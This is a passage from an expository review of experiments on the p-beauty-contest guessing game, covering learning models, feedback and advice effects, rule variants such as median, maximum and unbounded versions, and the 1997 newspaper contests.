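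For these imaginary players, a tendency to decrease would fit only half of the changes. The comparison between 73% and 58% therefore can't distinguish learning from random movement around a stable habit, though it is evidence against the idea that everyone's factor declined over time. Testing whether students learned from the results requires a rival model that also allows for random changes.

### Switching to the rules that win

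Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, built several such models and fitted them to the same data, using the 115 students in the seven sessions with p below 1. In the model that did best, a player chooses among four rules. She can repeat the previous average, which is level 0, or take one, two or three steps down from it. Her guess scatters around the number the rule gives.

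In Stahl's model, each player starts out favouring one of four rules. Each rule has a score w, and the probability that a player uses it is its exp(w) divided by the sum of exp(w) over all four rules. The estimated starting score is 3.15 for the favoured rule and 0 for the others, so a player has an 89% chance of using her favourite in round one and about a 4% chance of using each of the others.

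After each round, the scores change according to how well each rule would have done:

new w = 0.60 × old w + 0.17 × g

Here g is the probability density that the rule gave to the actual target. A rule that puts most of its guesses near the target has a large g and becomes more likely to be used in the next round. The 0.60 means that old leanings fade. Psychologists call the tendency to repeat what has worked the law of effect. Stahl's players repeat successful rules instead of successful numbers, which matters in this game because a number that won in one round is usually too high in the next.

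Stahl estimated that 42% of the students started out leaning towards level 0, 21% towards level 1, 28% towards level 2 and 4% towards level 3, though the last figure was not significantly different from zero. Another 6% guessed at random throughout. Stahl included this category because several students guessed 100 in the last two rounds. The level-0 share is large partly because the model lets level-0 guesses scatter very widely around 50, and so counts many guesses outside Nagel's intervals as level 0.

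The table compares this model with some of its rivals. A higher log-density means that the model made the students' actual guesses more probable.

| Model | What players do after the first round | Log-density |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learning | Switch towards rules that would have won | 301.9 |
| Bayesian rule learning | Update their beliefs about the best rule by Bayes' theorem | 281.0 |
| Learning direction | Move their factor part of the way towards the best one | 267.7 |
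| No rule learning | Switch rules at random, whatever the results | 263.2 |
| Simple adaptation | Take one step down from the last average | 115.4 |

To check the rule-learning model's lead over learning direction theory, Stahl generated 1,000 artificial data sets in which players followed learning direction theory, and fitted both models to each. The rule-learning model's lead was never more than 10.7 in these data sets, compared with 34.2 in the real data.

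Learning direction theory did only slightly better than the model in which students switched rules at random. This supports the suspicion that random movement could produce much of the 73%. But Nagel's hypothesis predicts only a direction, so Stahl had to assume that every player moves the same fraction of the way towards the best factor. Stahl's test rejects that version, and a version that let players differ in how strongly they react might have done better.

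In Stahl's estimates, players who started at low levels moved quickly to higher ones. A student in session 4 who initially leaned towards level 0 had a 71% chance of using level 2 by round four and a 13% chance of still using level 0. In session 5, where the median guess fell to 3, a student with the same start had a 62% chance of using level 3 by the last round. Level 3 became the most likely rule in three of the seven sessions, and level 2 remained the most likely in the other four.

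Stahl saw "strong support for increasing depth of reasoning" in the same guesses that led Nagel to the opposite conclusion. They disagree less than it seems, because Nagel asked whether the most common level rose above 2, while Stahl asked whether individuals moved up. Stahl found that students at levels 0 and 1 moved to level 2, a change that the most common level alone would not show. Players had little reason to go beyond level 2, because level 3 did badly in the early rounds, when many players were still guessing high.

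The word "reasoning" is harder to defend, because a player in Stahl's model only has to notice which multiple of the last average would have won. She does not need to think about what the others are thinking. If a student saw that a guess of somewhat less than half the previous average had won, and used the same fraction again, the model would classify her as a level-2 player. The model shows that people adopted lower multiples when lower multiples won, which is a form of learning, but not whether they understood why.

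In Stahl's 100,000 simulated runs of the seven sessions, players who began with a leaning towards level 2 won an average of 0.37 prizes over the four rounds, compared with 0.24 for level 1, 0.21 for level 3 and 0.19 for level 0. The model implies that players should eventually move beyond level 2 as the others catch up, but four rounds are too few to test this.

Gill and Prowse (2013), in *Cognitive ability and learning to play equilibrium*, ran a larger and longer experiment, in which 510 students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with p = 0.7. The students first took the Raven test, a set of visual puzzles that measures abstract reasoning, and Gill and Prowse split the students in each session into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 37% of cases in groups of high scorers and in 5% of cases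 in groups of low scorers.

All these groups received results after every round. If people only multiplied the last average by a habitual fraction, different habits could still make groups differ, but each person's fraction would not change. Gill and Prowse therefore fitted a level-k model in which some players move up one level during the session. In groups that mixed high and low scorers, the high scorers earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds, and the gap widened over time even though their average guesses stayed similar. Without the players who move up, the model could not reproduce that widening gap. This is better evidence for rising levels than Nagel's four rounds can give, although it does not show whether a player moved up by thinking about her opponents or by noticing what won.

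### Repetition without results

An experimenter can rule out learning from results by withholding them. Players who never see an average have no lower number to start from, so their reference point stays at 50. A player whose guess then falls from 33 to 22 has moved from level 1 to level 2. Neither learning direction theory nor the law of effect can explain the change, because both require a player to know what would have won.

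In the experiment reported in Weber (2003), *'Learning' with no feedback in a competitive guessing game*, people played ten rounds without any feedback. The title puts "learning" in quotation marks because, under most theories of learning in games, such players have nothing to learn from.

Even without feedback, players' depth of reasoning increased overall in small steps as the rounds went by. Runco (2012), in *Estimating depth of reasoning in a repeated guessing game with no feedback*, reanalysed the guesses with mixture models, which treat the observed guesses as a blend of several distributions, one for each level. Runco assigned every player to a level in every round and counted the moves between levels. From one round to the next, most players stayed at the same level or moved up by one or two. Players at levels 0 and 1 were more likely to move up than players at levels 2 and 3. In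 some versions of the model, players at the highest levels had a fairly large chance of falling back.

Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody's thinking improved, because random changes can only move a player at level 0 up and a player at the highest level down. But random changes would not make the whole group's depth of reasoning rise steadily over ten rounds. That rise is the important result, because it means that people's guesses can move towards 0 when they think again about the same problem.

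It is less clear how far the result applies to Nagel's sessions. A person asked the same question ten times may suspect that the experimenter wants a different answer. She may also expect the other players to lower their guesses with each repetition, and so lower her own. That expectation involves reasoning about others, but it depends on the repetition and need not reflect a better understanding of the game.

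Rick and Weber (2010), in *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback*, looked for signs that players understood iterated dominance by changing the game. Players should be able to apply it to a new game with a similar structure if they understand it, but not if they have only found a number that works. In three experiments, people who played without feedback learned iterated dominance and applied it to new games, whereas those who played the initial games with feedback typically did not carry it over.

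Requiring players to explain their choices had much the same effect as withholding results, and could substitute for it. Rick and Weber conclude that players who receive no results think more deeply about the game, as people do when they have to explain their choices. If so, results can hinder understanding, presumably because players who see which choice won have less need to work out why it won.

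This favours Nagel's interpretation of her own sessions. Her students received full results after every round, and explaining their choices was optional. Rick and Weber would expect people in those conditions to adapt without gaining much insight. Nagel did not give her students a new game afterwards, so her data cannot confirm her interpretation.

### Newcomers, past results and advice

*Competing Against Experienced and Inexperienced Players* (Slonim, 2005) reports two experiments with games similar to Nagel's, in which people who had already played met people who had not. Newcomers behaved the same whether or not their opponents had experience. But players quickly learned to take their opponents' experience into account, and guesses stopped moving towards the equilibrium whenever new players joined. Experienced players earned more than newcomers.

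Experienced players did well against newcomers because they had learned to expect higher guesses from beginners. If experience had taught them that 0 is the right answer, they would have guessed very low and often lost, since newcomers tend to start in the thirties. Mechanically guessing a fixed fraction of the last average they had seen would have caused the same problem. The low guesses at the end of Nagel's sessions therefore probably depended on what each group had been through together, and the same students might well have guessed higher the next day in a room full of newcomers.

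In Innsbruck, Kocher, Sutter and Wakolbinger (2007) studied what people gain from others' experience in *The Impact of Naïve Advice and Observational Learning in Beauty-contest Games*. They had 96 students play four rounds in groups of three, with p = 2/3 and a prize of €7 per round. The first 33 students played an ordinary game, then wrote advice for future players, suggesting a first number, a reason for it and a strategy for the later rounds. To encourage serious advice, the experimenters promised to pay four randomly chosen advisers three times what one of their readers earned.

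In the remaining groups, one of the three members received extra information. In eleven groups, this member saw a table of the average number and average target from each round of the ordinary game. In ten groups, this member instead received photocopies of four handwritten advice sheets. The other two members knew that someone in the group had the information, but not who.

| | Median, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average earnings |
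|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member with past results | 21.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 | €11.76 |
| Others in the same groups | 33.3 | 22.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 | €8.16 |
| Member with advice | 20.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | €17.03 |
| Others in the same groups | 34.7 | 22.3 | 8.8 | 5.5 | €5.48 |

A player with no advantage could expect to win €9.33, since three people competed for four prizes of €7. The uninformed members did not lower their first guesses to allow for a better-informed opponent, just as Slonim's newcomers did not adjust to experienced players. In groups with either kind of information, guesses in rounds three and four were significantly lower than in the ordinary game.

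The students who were given past results won significantly more often than their opponents in round one, but not in any later round, and their lead in total earnings was not significant. One reason is that they stayed too close to the table of past results. In round three their median guess was 14.0, near the earlier groups' target of 13.6, while the others in their own groups had already gone down to 9.2. Kocher and colleagues calculated that the informed students would have earned more by copying the target from the table in every round. They would have done better still by starting from the table and then adjusting to how their own group was playing.

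The quality of the advice varied. The four suggestions for the first round were 0, 13.5, 27 and 30, and a student who chose 0 would have earned the least. The sheet that suggested 13.5 also recommended slowly raising the number in later rounds, which is the wrong direction. Yet students with advice earned about three times as much as their opponents. In the first round, they also earned more than they would have by following any one of the four suggestions. Kocher and colleagues think that the conflicting opinions forced students to work out their own view.

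That would fit Rick and Weber's finding that people learn more when something makes them think about the game. But the students with advice did not earn significantly more than the students with past results (p = 0.16), so the apparent advantage of advice may be due to chance in a small sample. Kocher and colleagues also describe an experiment, published by Sbriglia in 2004, in which each round's winner left the game and gave an explanation that the remaining players read. Guesses fell considerably faster than in a version without explanations. A winner's explanation contains both a reason and a hint about a good number, so this result doesn't show which one the readers used.

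The Innsbruck data also show how easily information can be mistaken for reasoning. Kocher and colleagues estimated the average number of reasoning steps behind the first-round guesses, using a model in which each player responds to a mix of lower-level players. The estimate was 1.07 for the ordinary game, 2.36 for students with past results and 3.13 for students with advice. The experimenters had assigned the information at random, so the informed students were probably not much better at reasoning than the rest. Someone who reads that the last target was 21.9 and guesses 21 counts as roughly a level-2 player without having reasoned through any steps. From round two onwards, all of Nagel's students had this kind of information.

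## Changing the rules: median, maximum, group size and number of rounds

Nagel's students aimed at a fraction of the average, and a few large guesses can move an average a long way. Her three sessions with p = 1/2 show how far:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1, median | 17 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Session 1, mean | 23.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Session 2, median | 30 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.57 |
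| Session 2, mean | 33.2 | 12.1 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| Session 3, median | 14 | 6 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| Session 3, mean | 24.2 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

In session 2, the median guess fell from 3.3 to 0.57 between rounds three and four, while the mean rose from 3.8 to 13.0. One guess of 100 among 16 players adds only 6.25 to the mean, so at least two students must have guessed far above the rest. The target in round four was 6.5, higher than the previous round's average. A student who repeated that average would have missed the target by 2.7, and one who took two steps down from it, to 0.95, would have missed by more than 5.

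Duffy and Nagel thought that frustration might have led a few players to name very large numbers. When they repeated the game, some players again named higher numbers in the third and fourth rounds than at the start. A player who expects this has a reason to guess higher, even if she could reason all the way to 0. Guesses might therefore understate how deeply people can reason, and Duffy and Nagel changed the rules to test this.

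Large guesses also make it harder to measure how fast guesses fall. Between the first and fourth rounds, the session medians fell by 88 to 98% when p was 1/2 and by 70 to 91% when p was 2/3, and Nagel found the difference significant at the 5% level. The session means fell by 61 to 98% and 58 to 92%, respectively, and the difference was not significant. She trusted the medians, because a single high number can distort a mean, and concluded that how fast guesses fall depends on p.

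### Three targets with the same equilibrium

Duffy and Nagel kept p at 1/2 and changed the number it multiplied. The target was half the median guess in one version, half the mean in another and half the maximum in a third. The median is the middle guess when all the guesses are in order, so a guess of 100 affects it no more than any other guess above the middle. In the maximum game, the highest guess is the only one that affects the target. A group of 15 shows the difference:

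| Guesses | Half the median | Half the mean | Half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 players name 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 players name 4, one names 100 | 2 | 5.2 | 50 |

Duffy and Nagel expected players in the median game to worry less about extreme guesses and to get closest to 0. They expected players in the maximum game, where one person's guess sets the target for everyone, to stay furthest from 0.

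Everyone naming 0 is the equilibrium in all three versions, but in the maximum game this is true only for multipliers up to 1/2. Suppose everyone names 0 and one player switches to 100. With p = 1/2, the target becomes 50, every player is 50 away from it, and they still share the prize. With p = 0.6, the target becomes 60, and the player at 100 is only 40 away and wins the whole prize, so everyone naming 0 is not an equilibrium.

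Even with p = 1/2, if one player guesses high in a group that has reached 0, she loses nothing in the maximum game but loses her share of the prize in the other two versions. The equilibrium is therefore weaker in the maximum game, which is another reason to expect less agreement there.

The players were University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, and each took part in only one session. Duffy and Nagel ran three four-round sessions and one ten-round session for each version, 12 sessions in all. The procedure was close to that of Nagel's earlier experiment, with full results after every round and a fixed prize for each winner, so the mean sessions also served as a replication.

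Because the equilibrium is the same in all three versions, Duffy and Nagel attributed any differences in behaviour to framing. Framing usually refers to different descriptions of the same problem, but these versions are not quite the same problem. When guesses are above 0, the rules affect which ones win, so a sensible player who doubts that the others will name 0 should guess differently in each version.

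Duffy and Nagel's economic interpretation is more helpful. In the median game, a player can concentrate on what they call market fundamentals, such as p and the last market average. In the maximum game, she has to speculate about the people who will choose the highest numbers. Duffy and Nagel compare these people to the "ignorant individuals" in Keynes's account of the stock market.

### First guesses and the starting point

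Nobody guessed 0 in the first round of any session. Duffy and Nagel pooled the first guesses from the four sessions of each version and compared the versions with a robust rank-order test. This test resembles the Mann-Whitney test but does not require the guesses in the two groups to be equally spread out. They found no detectable difference between the median and mean games. First guesses in the maximum game were significantly higher than in either of the other two.

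People guessed similarly in the median and mean games, which suggests that fear of extreme guesses did not keep them away from 0 at the start. If many students could reason to 0 and held back only because a few large numbers might pull up the average, they should have guessed lower when the target depended on the median. The level model predicts no difference, because guesses spread evenly from 0 to 100 have an expected mean and median of 50.

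This does not rule out doubt about the other players. A player who expects most of the group to guess high expects both a high median and a high mean, so switching to the median removes only the worry that a small minority will pull the mean up. There may also be a small difference that the test did not detect.

Duffy and Nagel preferred to explain the higher guesses in the maximum game by a different starting point, though they could also mean that people reason less deeply when the target depends on one extreme player. The maximum game draws players' attention to the highest guess, which can be as high as 100. Assuming that others guess at random gives a similar starting point. If 15 opponents spread their guesses evenly from 0 to 100, the highest will be 93.75 on average, so a player who takes one step should guess about 47 rather than 25.

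To compare the two starting points, Duffy and Nagel sorted the first guesses into levels, using intervals that extend half a step in each direction and so leave no gaps. For p = 1/2 the intervals are:

| Level | Starting from 50 | Starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4 to 70.7 | above 70.7 |
| 1 | 17.7 to 35.4 | 35.4 to 70.7 |
| 2 | 8.8 to 17.7 | 17.7 to 35.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 to 8.8 | 8.8 to 17.7 |

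Changing the assumed starting point from 50 to 100 raises the level assigned to every guess by exactly one. A player who names 25 in the maximum game has taken one step if she started from 50 and two if she started from 100, and we can't tell which from her guess alone. Duffy and Nagel assumed that people's depth of reasoning is roughly the same in all three games, so they chose the starting points that made the distributions of levels look alike. These were 50 in the median and mean games and 100 in the maximum game.

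The assumption is reasonable, since Duffy and Nagel recruited students for all three versions from the same university. But because of it, the maximum game cannot provide independent evidence that depth of reasoning stays constant when the rules change. A starting point of 100 also fits levels 1 and 2 better partly because it makes their intervals wider. If players picked numbers evenly from 0 to 100, about 53% of guesses would land in those levels with a starting point of 100, compared with 27% with a starting point of 50. The stronger argument for 100 is that a player who has to predict a maximum has little reason to begin at the midpoint.

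### Why the median game fell fastest

After the first round, guesses moved towards 0 at different speeds in the three games. Duffy and Nagel calculated the percentage change in each session's median guess between rounds one and four. As they had predicted, it fell significantly more in the median game than in the mean game, and significantly more in the mean game than in the maximum game.

Each of these comparisons is between four sessions of one game and four of another. Eight ranks can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even if guesses had fallen further in every session of one game than in every session of the other, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 70. The order is fairly well supported, but we can learn little from the data about the size of the differences. Nagel's 1995 article, which mentions early results from the same project, describes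 fourth-round guesses in the median game as only "slightly lower" than those in the mean game.

The order can arise without any difference in how people think. Take a group of 15 with p = 1/2 in which nine players always take two steps down from the last reference point, five take one step, and one player just repeats it. The reference point is the previous round's median, mean or maximum, depending on the version. It then shrinks as follows:

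| Target based on | Reference point after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% of its old value | 1.6% |
| Mean | 38% | 5.6% |
| Maximum | 100% | 100% |

How quickly the target number falls from round to round depends on the middle choice in the median game and on the highest choice in the maximum game. In the mean game every choice counts, so one player who repeats their number from the previous round slows the fall but doesn't stop it.

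This works only if the middle player reasons fairly deeply. If seven players took two steps, seven took one and one repeated the reference point, the median would fall to 50% of its old value and the mean to 42%, so the mean game would be faster. In Nagel's sessions with p = 1/2, at least 60% of the guesses in each round after the first were at level 2 or beyond, so those players were closer to the group in the table.

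Duffy and Nagel's measurements of depth also fit this explanation. In rounds two to four, most guesses in every version stayed at low levels, and the share at the highest levels did not differ significantly between any two versions. Duffy and Nagel also found no significant evidence that depth increased over the first four rounds, which agrees with Nagel's conclusion about her own students.

A learning model in which players do not reason about their opponents can produce similar patterns. Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2024), in *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games*, simulated players who each keep a collection of possible guesses, copy the ones that would have done well in the last round and occasionally try new ones. With standard settings, the model reproduced the main movements over time, and the differences between versions, in both Nagel's experiment and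 Duffy and Nagel's. Faster convergence in the median game is therefore poor evidence of deeper thought, although the simulations do not show that the students learned in the same way.

In the first few rounds of the maximum game, most players found that their guesses had been below half the maximum. Most of those players then raised their adjustment factor, so their measured depth fell. They had learned that somebody in the room would guess high, and taking fewer steps was the right response. The result is surprising because game theorists usually expect experience to teach people to take more steps.

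Learning direction theory also predicts this. Duffy and Nagel tested the theory on each change between rounds by counting the sessions in which more than half of the players' adjustments went in the predicted direction. For all three changes in the first four rounds, there were significantly more such sessions than chance would produce. But one half is an easy standard to beat, because players who pick their factors at random could also exceed it. The same problem applies to Nagel's 73%.

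### What ten rounds added

Four rounds may be too few for people to learn to reason more deeply, so Duffy and Nagel ran one session of each version for ten rounds. The median game again ended closest to 0 and the maximum game furthest from it.

Players in the median session showed signs of deeper reasoning in the last four rounds, when the shallowest guesses disappeared. Players in the maximum session showed no such increase in depth, even after ten rounds. Duffy and Nagel suggested that people may learn to reason more deeply if they have enough time and if extreme guesses have little influence on the target.

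Each of these results comes from a single session. Players see one another's guesses and react to them, so a group that plays ten rounds together provides only one independent observation of how a group develops, no matter how many guesses its members make. One player who kept choosing high numbers could have kept the maximum session high. One player who chose very low numbers early could have given the median group an example to follow, so a second median session might have looked quite different.

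Depth also becomes harder to interpret when guesses are close to 0. Players could name any real number, so if the last median was 1, a player could write 0.01. Her depth would be 6.6, because 1 has to be halved between six and seven times to reach 0.01. She may have worked through that many steps, but it is more likely that she noticed the numbers falling and decided to get well ahead of them. A guess of exactly 0 has infinite depth, however the player chose it.

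Learning direction theory did less well in the later rounds. Over the last six changes between rounds, it predicted what most players did five times in the median session and four times in the mean session. In the maximum session, it often failed to do so. Duffy and Nagel acknowledged that a proper test would need more than one ten-round session of each version.

They explained the difference by how the winning number moved. In the median session it fell steadily, so the last round was a good guide to the next. In the mean session a few extreme guesses occasionally interrupted the fall, and in the maximum session there was no visible trend. Suppose that the maximum jumps from 20 to 80 because one player guesses wildly. Learning direction theory uses only the last result, so it predicts that everyone who guessed below 40 should now raise her factor. But a player who remembers the earlier rounds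 may well treat the jump as an accident and ignore it.

### Groups of three and groups of seven

One person's guess also has more influence in a smaller group. Changing one guess from 0 to 100 raises the average by 6.25 in a group of 16, 14.3 in a group of seven and 33.3 in a group of three. In *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best Response in Experimental "p-Beauty Contests"*, Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) compared groups of three with groups of seven over ten rounds. They also varied p and the range of permitted numbers, and some of their subjects had already played a similar game.

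They introduced the game with a story about a long, thin country like Chile, with a few natural attractions at its northern tip. Several developers each choose a place on the coast for a resort. The government will then build an airport at the average of all the locations, including the attractions, and the resort closest to the airport will get extra visitors. The solution is for every developer to build right next to the attractions.

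The story shows where a multiplier below 1 might come from. If distance is measured from the northern tip, the attractions count as zeros and lower the average. With seven developers and three attractions, the airport is at 7/10 of the developers' average distance, so the developers are playing the guessing game with p = 0.7.

Ho and colleagues had players choose from 0 to 100 when p was 0.7 or 0.9, which made the equilibrium 0, and from 100 to 200 when p was 1.1 or 1.3, which made the equilibrium 200. Raising the lower limit to 100 solves a problem with Nagel's p = 4/3 sessions, in which no guess was dominated. If p is 1.3 and nobody can choose below 100, the target is at least 130, so players can rule out lower guesses. Repeating this reasoning raises the minimum to 169 and then past 200.

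| p | Range | Equilibrium | Rounds of elimination needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0–100 | 0 | Infinitely many (13 to get below 1) |
| 0.9 | 0–100 | 0 | Infinitely many (44 to get below 1) |
| 1.1 | 100–200 | 200 | 8 |
| 1.3 | 100–200 | 200 | 3 |

If people fail to reach equilibrium because elimination never ends, they should do much better in a game that takes three rounds of elimination to solve. But good results in that game would also be compatible with very shallow reasoning. A player who ignores elimination, starts at the midpoint of 150 and takes a single step with p = 1.3 guesses 195, which is close to the equilibrium of 200.

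The multiplier p also mechanically affects how quickly guesses fall. Suppose a group starts with an average of 50 and everyone then guesses p times the previous round's average. After ten such steps, the average is 1.4 if p is 0.7 but 17.4 if p is 0.9. An experimenter who looked only at the final guesses might conclude that one group had learned far more than the other, although both had followed the same rule.

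Ho and colleagues found that p, the number of players and experience with a similar game all affected choices and learning. Groups reliably reached the equilibrium when they repeated the game, but groups of three converged more slowly than groups of seven. The median number of steps in the first round was one or two, as in Nagel's sessions.

Best-reply arithmetic predicts the opposite. A player's own guess affects the average more in a small group, so she has to correct for it more. With p = 0.7, she should multiply the average she expects from the others by 0.61 in a group of three and by 0.67 in a group of seven. If people made this correction, guesses should have fallen faster in the smaller groups.

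Duffy and Nagel explained the slower fall by comparing groups of three with their maximum game. In a group of three, one player can keep the target high for everyone else. It could also make sense for a player to try to steer the game by misleading the other two in an early round, because she can move the average by one point by changing her guess by only three. The slower convergence fits both explanations, and neither requires people in small groups to be worse at reasoning.

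Choices in the later rounds fitted fairly well with players either giving a best reply to the previous guesses or expecting the others to do so and going one step further. Learning direction theory fitted less well. Duffy and Nagel thought small groups might explain this too, because in a group of three one odd guess can interrupt the trend that the theory relies on.

Rick and Weber found that people who learn with feedback typically do not carry iterated dominance over to a new game. Ho and colleagues' result on the effect of earlier play does not necessarily contradict this. Someone who has played before may remember that the numbers kept moving towards one end of the range, and that memory could change how she plays the next game even if she never worked out why.

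### Guessing without limits

The maximum game suggests that people's starting point depends on the rules. Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019), in *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, tested this more directly by removing the limits on guesses. Players could name any number, including negative ones, with up to two decimal places. Everyone naming 0 is still the equilibrium when p is 2/3, but there is no longer a highest number from which to start elimination, or a midpoint of 50.

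In the first game of this kind, 40 subjects in Pittsburgh played with p = 2/3 before seeing any other version. Benhabib and colleagues compared their guesses with the first-round guesses from Nagel's sessions:

| | Limits of 0 and 100 (Nagel) | No limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean guess | 36.73 | 14.03 |
| Guesses from 0 to 10 | Less than 10% | 55% |
| Negative guesses | Not allowed | None |

The difference was significant at the 1% level. Benhabib and colleagues concluded that the range from 0 to 100 gives players an anchor, a prominent number on which they rely too heavily. Without a range, 0 is the natural middle of all possible numbers. If level-0 players pick it, players at every higher level also guess 0, so a guess of 0 in this game is not evidence of deep reasoning.

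Removing the limits was not the only change, however. Nagel's winner took the whole prize, whereas Benhabib and colleagues paid each player according to her own accuracy:

points = 100 − (guess − target)²

A player who misses by 5 loses 25 points, and one who misses by 9 loses 81. This rule therefore penalises wild guesses heavily, whereas Nagel's losing students faced no penalty for them. The target also left out the player's own guess, and was two thirds of the average of the other players' guesses. Benhabib and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which payment by distance made no difference to behaviour, and the effect of leaving out one's own guess is small. Benhabib and colleagues also excluded guesses beyond 100 in either direction, which made up only 1.4% of choices in the whole experiment.

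The two groups of students also played about a quarter of a century apart, in different countries. Growing familiarity with the game is unlikely to explain the mean of 14, because recent guesses with the usual multiplier are close to Nagel's. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports 72 numbers that players suggested to their teammates with p = 2/3. They ranged from 1 to 100, with a mean of 36.56 and a median of 33, compared with Nagel's 36.73 and 33. The most likely cause of the low mean is the lack of limits on guesses, although only an experiment that randomly assigned people to play with or without limits, under the same payment rule, could establish this.

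Even without limits, not everyone began at 0. A mean of 14 would result if everyone took one step from 21, or two steps from about 32. Some players may have imagined their own range, such as 1 to 100, which people often use when asked to pick a number. Benhabib and colleagues did not ask for starting points, so their data cannot separate players who started from 0 and made small errors from players who started higher and reasoned down.

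The same 40 subjects then played with other multipliers, including negative ones, without learning any results in between. With p = −2/3, a player who expects the others to average 30 should name −20. If she expects them to reason that way, she should name 13.3, and the next step is −8.9. Successive levels fall on opposite sides of the equilibrium of 0, so in a group that mixes them the errors can cancel out, leaving an average near 0 even though the members have taken only one or two steps. Across all the subjects in the experiment, 95.6% of guesses were positive when p was positive, compared with 44.7% when p was negative.

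Benhabib and colleagues also ran a version in which each player received a new anchor, a private number drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0. Her target was this number plus p times the others' average. If everyone names their private number, the others' average should be about 0, so each player's target is her own number. Naming it is therefore an equilibrium, and it is also the simplest thing to do. It was the most common choice, although only 14 to 18% of choices matched the private number exactly, depending on the order in which people played the games.

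That order mattered a great deal. Another 80 subjects played games with private numbers before the plain game without limits. When p was positive, their guesses in the plain game were lower on average, and varied less, than those of the people who had begun with it. They had received no results, so they could not have learned which guesses would win. Benhabib and colleagues think the private numbers had made 0 a strong anchor, which the players carried into the plain game.

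The effect also worked in the other direction, as people who had begun with the plain game continued to make scattered guesses after they received private numbers. According to Benhabib and colleagues, these players already believed that the average might be far from 0, and the new information did not change that belief.

Experimenters who use the level model therefore have to justify their starting point separately for each game. For Nagel's original rules there is direct evidence for 50, because Burchardi and Penczynski found starting points close to it in players' written accounts. There is no equally direct evidence for 100 in the maximum game or for 0 in the game without limits. In those games, researchers who choose a starting point because it makes the guesses look like one or two steps of reasoning cannot then use the same guesses as proof that people reason that way.

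## Students, newspaper readers and game theorists

Most of the players in these experiments were students. In 1997, newspaper readers played the game with p = 2/3. Richard Thaler ran a contest in the *Financial Times*, and Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nagel ran one in *Expansión*. Both contests appeared in June, and neither side knew of the other's plans. Five months later, Nagel and Reinhard Selten ran a third contest in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*.

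Nagel and colleagues compared the three contests with one another and with 14 smaller experiments. They wanted to know whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory and how much results depend on the subject pool, the population an experiment recruits from.

### Three contests in print

| | *Financial Times* | *Expansión* | *Spektrum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | about 1,470 | 3,696 | about 2,730 |
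| Numbers allowed | Whole numbers, 0–100 | Any number, 1–100 | Any number, 0–100 |
| Prize | Two Club Class return tickets to New York or Chicago | 100,000 pesetas (about $800) | 1,000 DM (about $600) |
| Time to enter | 13 days | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Method of entry | Postcard | Letter, fax or e-mail | Letter or e-mail |
| Entry limit | One per household, UK residents aged 18 or over | One per person | One per person |
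| Explanation of the choice | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Average | 18.91 | 25.47 | 22.08 |
| Two thirds of the average | 12.61 | 16.98 | 14.72 |
| Winning entry | 13 | 16.99 | 14.7 |

In all three contests, the most popular entries were 33, 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 in the *Financial Times*, 1 in *Expansión* and 0 in *Spektrum*. There was a weaker cluster around the level-3 guess of 15, and no notable peak between 15 and the equilibrium. The title *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* reflects this pattern, in which readers seemed to take one, two or perhaps three steps of reasoning, or to reason all the way to the equilibrium.

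The peaks are more convincing in the *Expansión* data than in Bonn, where two or three students could create or remove a peak at a single number. If the 3,696 *Expansión* readers had spread their choices evenly, each whole number would have received about 37 entries, and chance would rarely have given any number more than 55.

The newspaper readers guessed lower than Nagel's students in Bonn, who had averaged 36.73. About 13% of the readers chose the equilibrium and none of the students did, but this accounts for only part of the gap. Without those entries, the readers' average across the three contests rises from about 23 to about 26, still about ten points below the students'.

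### What could have moved the guesses

The three publications printed different instructions. A lawyer for the *Financial Times* thought allowing decimals would make the contest a game of pure luck, and therefore illegal gambling. Thaler had to limit entrants to whole numbers, which made ties more common. Entrants also had to explain their choice in no more than 25 words. The lawyer believed these explanations could help prove in court that the contest involved skill, and the judges used them to break ties.

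Having to explain a choice can make people think harder about it, as Rick and Weber found in their repeated games. In the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*, where comments were optional, entries with a comment averaged 25.2 and those without averaged 25.5. This suggests that writing an explanation made little difference, but readers chose whether to comment, and some may have picked their number before deciding to explain it. A compulsory explanation could also discourage people with little interest in the puzzle from entering.

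Nagel and colleagues wondered whether e-mail had the opposite effect, attracting people who did not want to spend even a moment on the problem. They found no significant difference between the numbers that readers sent by post and by e-mail.

The *Financial Times* was also the only one of the three to give a worked example, Thaler's five-player game in which 20 wins. Guesses above 50 were much rarer there than in the other two contests. The example may have led readers to choose low numbers or helped them understand the rules. Nagel and colleagues suggest it could also explain why more people chose 0 and 1 in the *Financial Times* than in *Expansión*. The most common guess was 22 rather than 20, so readers did not simply copy the example's winning number.

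*Expansión* defined the target and compared the game to playing the stock market. *Spektrum* printed a fairy tale about the country of Hairia, where the most beautiful person is the one whose hair is two thirds of the average length, but did not explain what an average was. Selten and Nagel had submitted a story about noses, but the editor changed it. Nagel and colleagues doubted that the editors' changes mattered much, but they could not test this because each publication printed only one version of the instructions.

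Unlike students in a laboratory, readers could also gather evidence before they entered. Some tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes, and others used spreadsheets to calculate the best reply to an imagined set of guesses, many of them at 33 and 22. Of the 21 *Spektrum* readers who mentioned running a trial, about half chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. The winning entries in all three contests were in that range.

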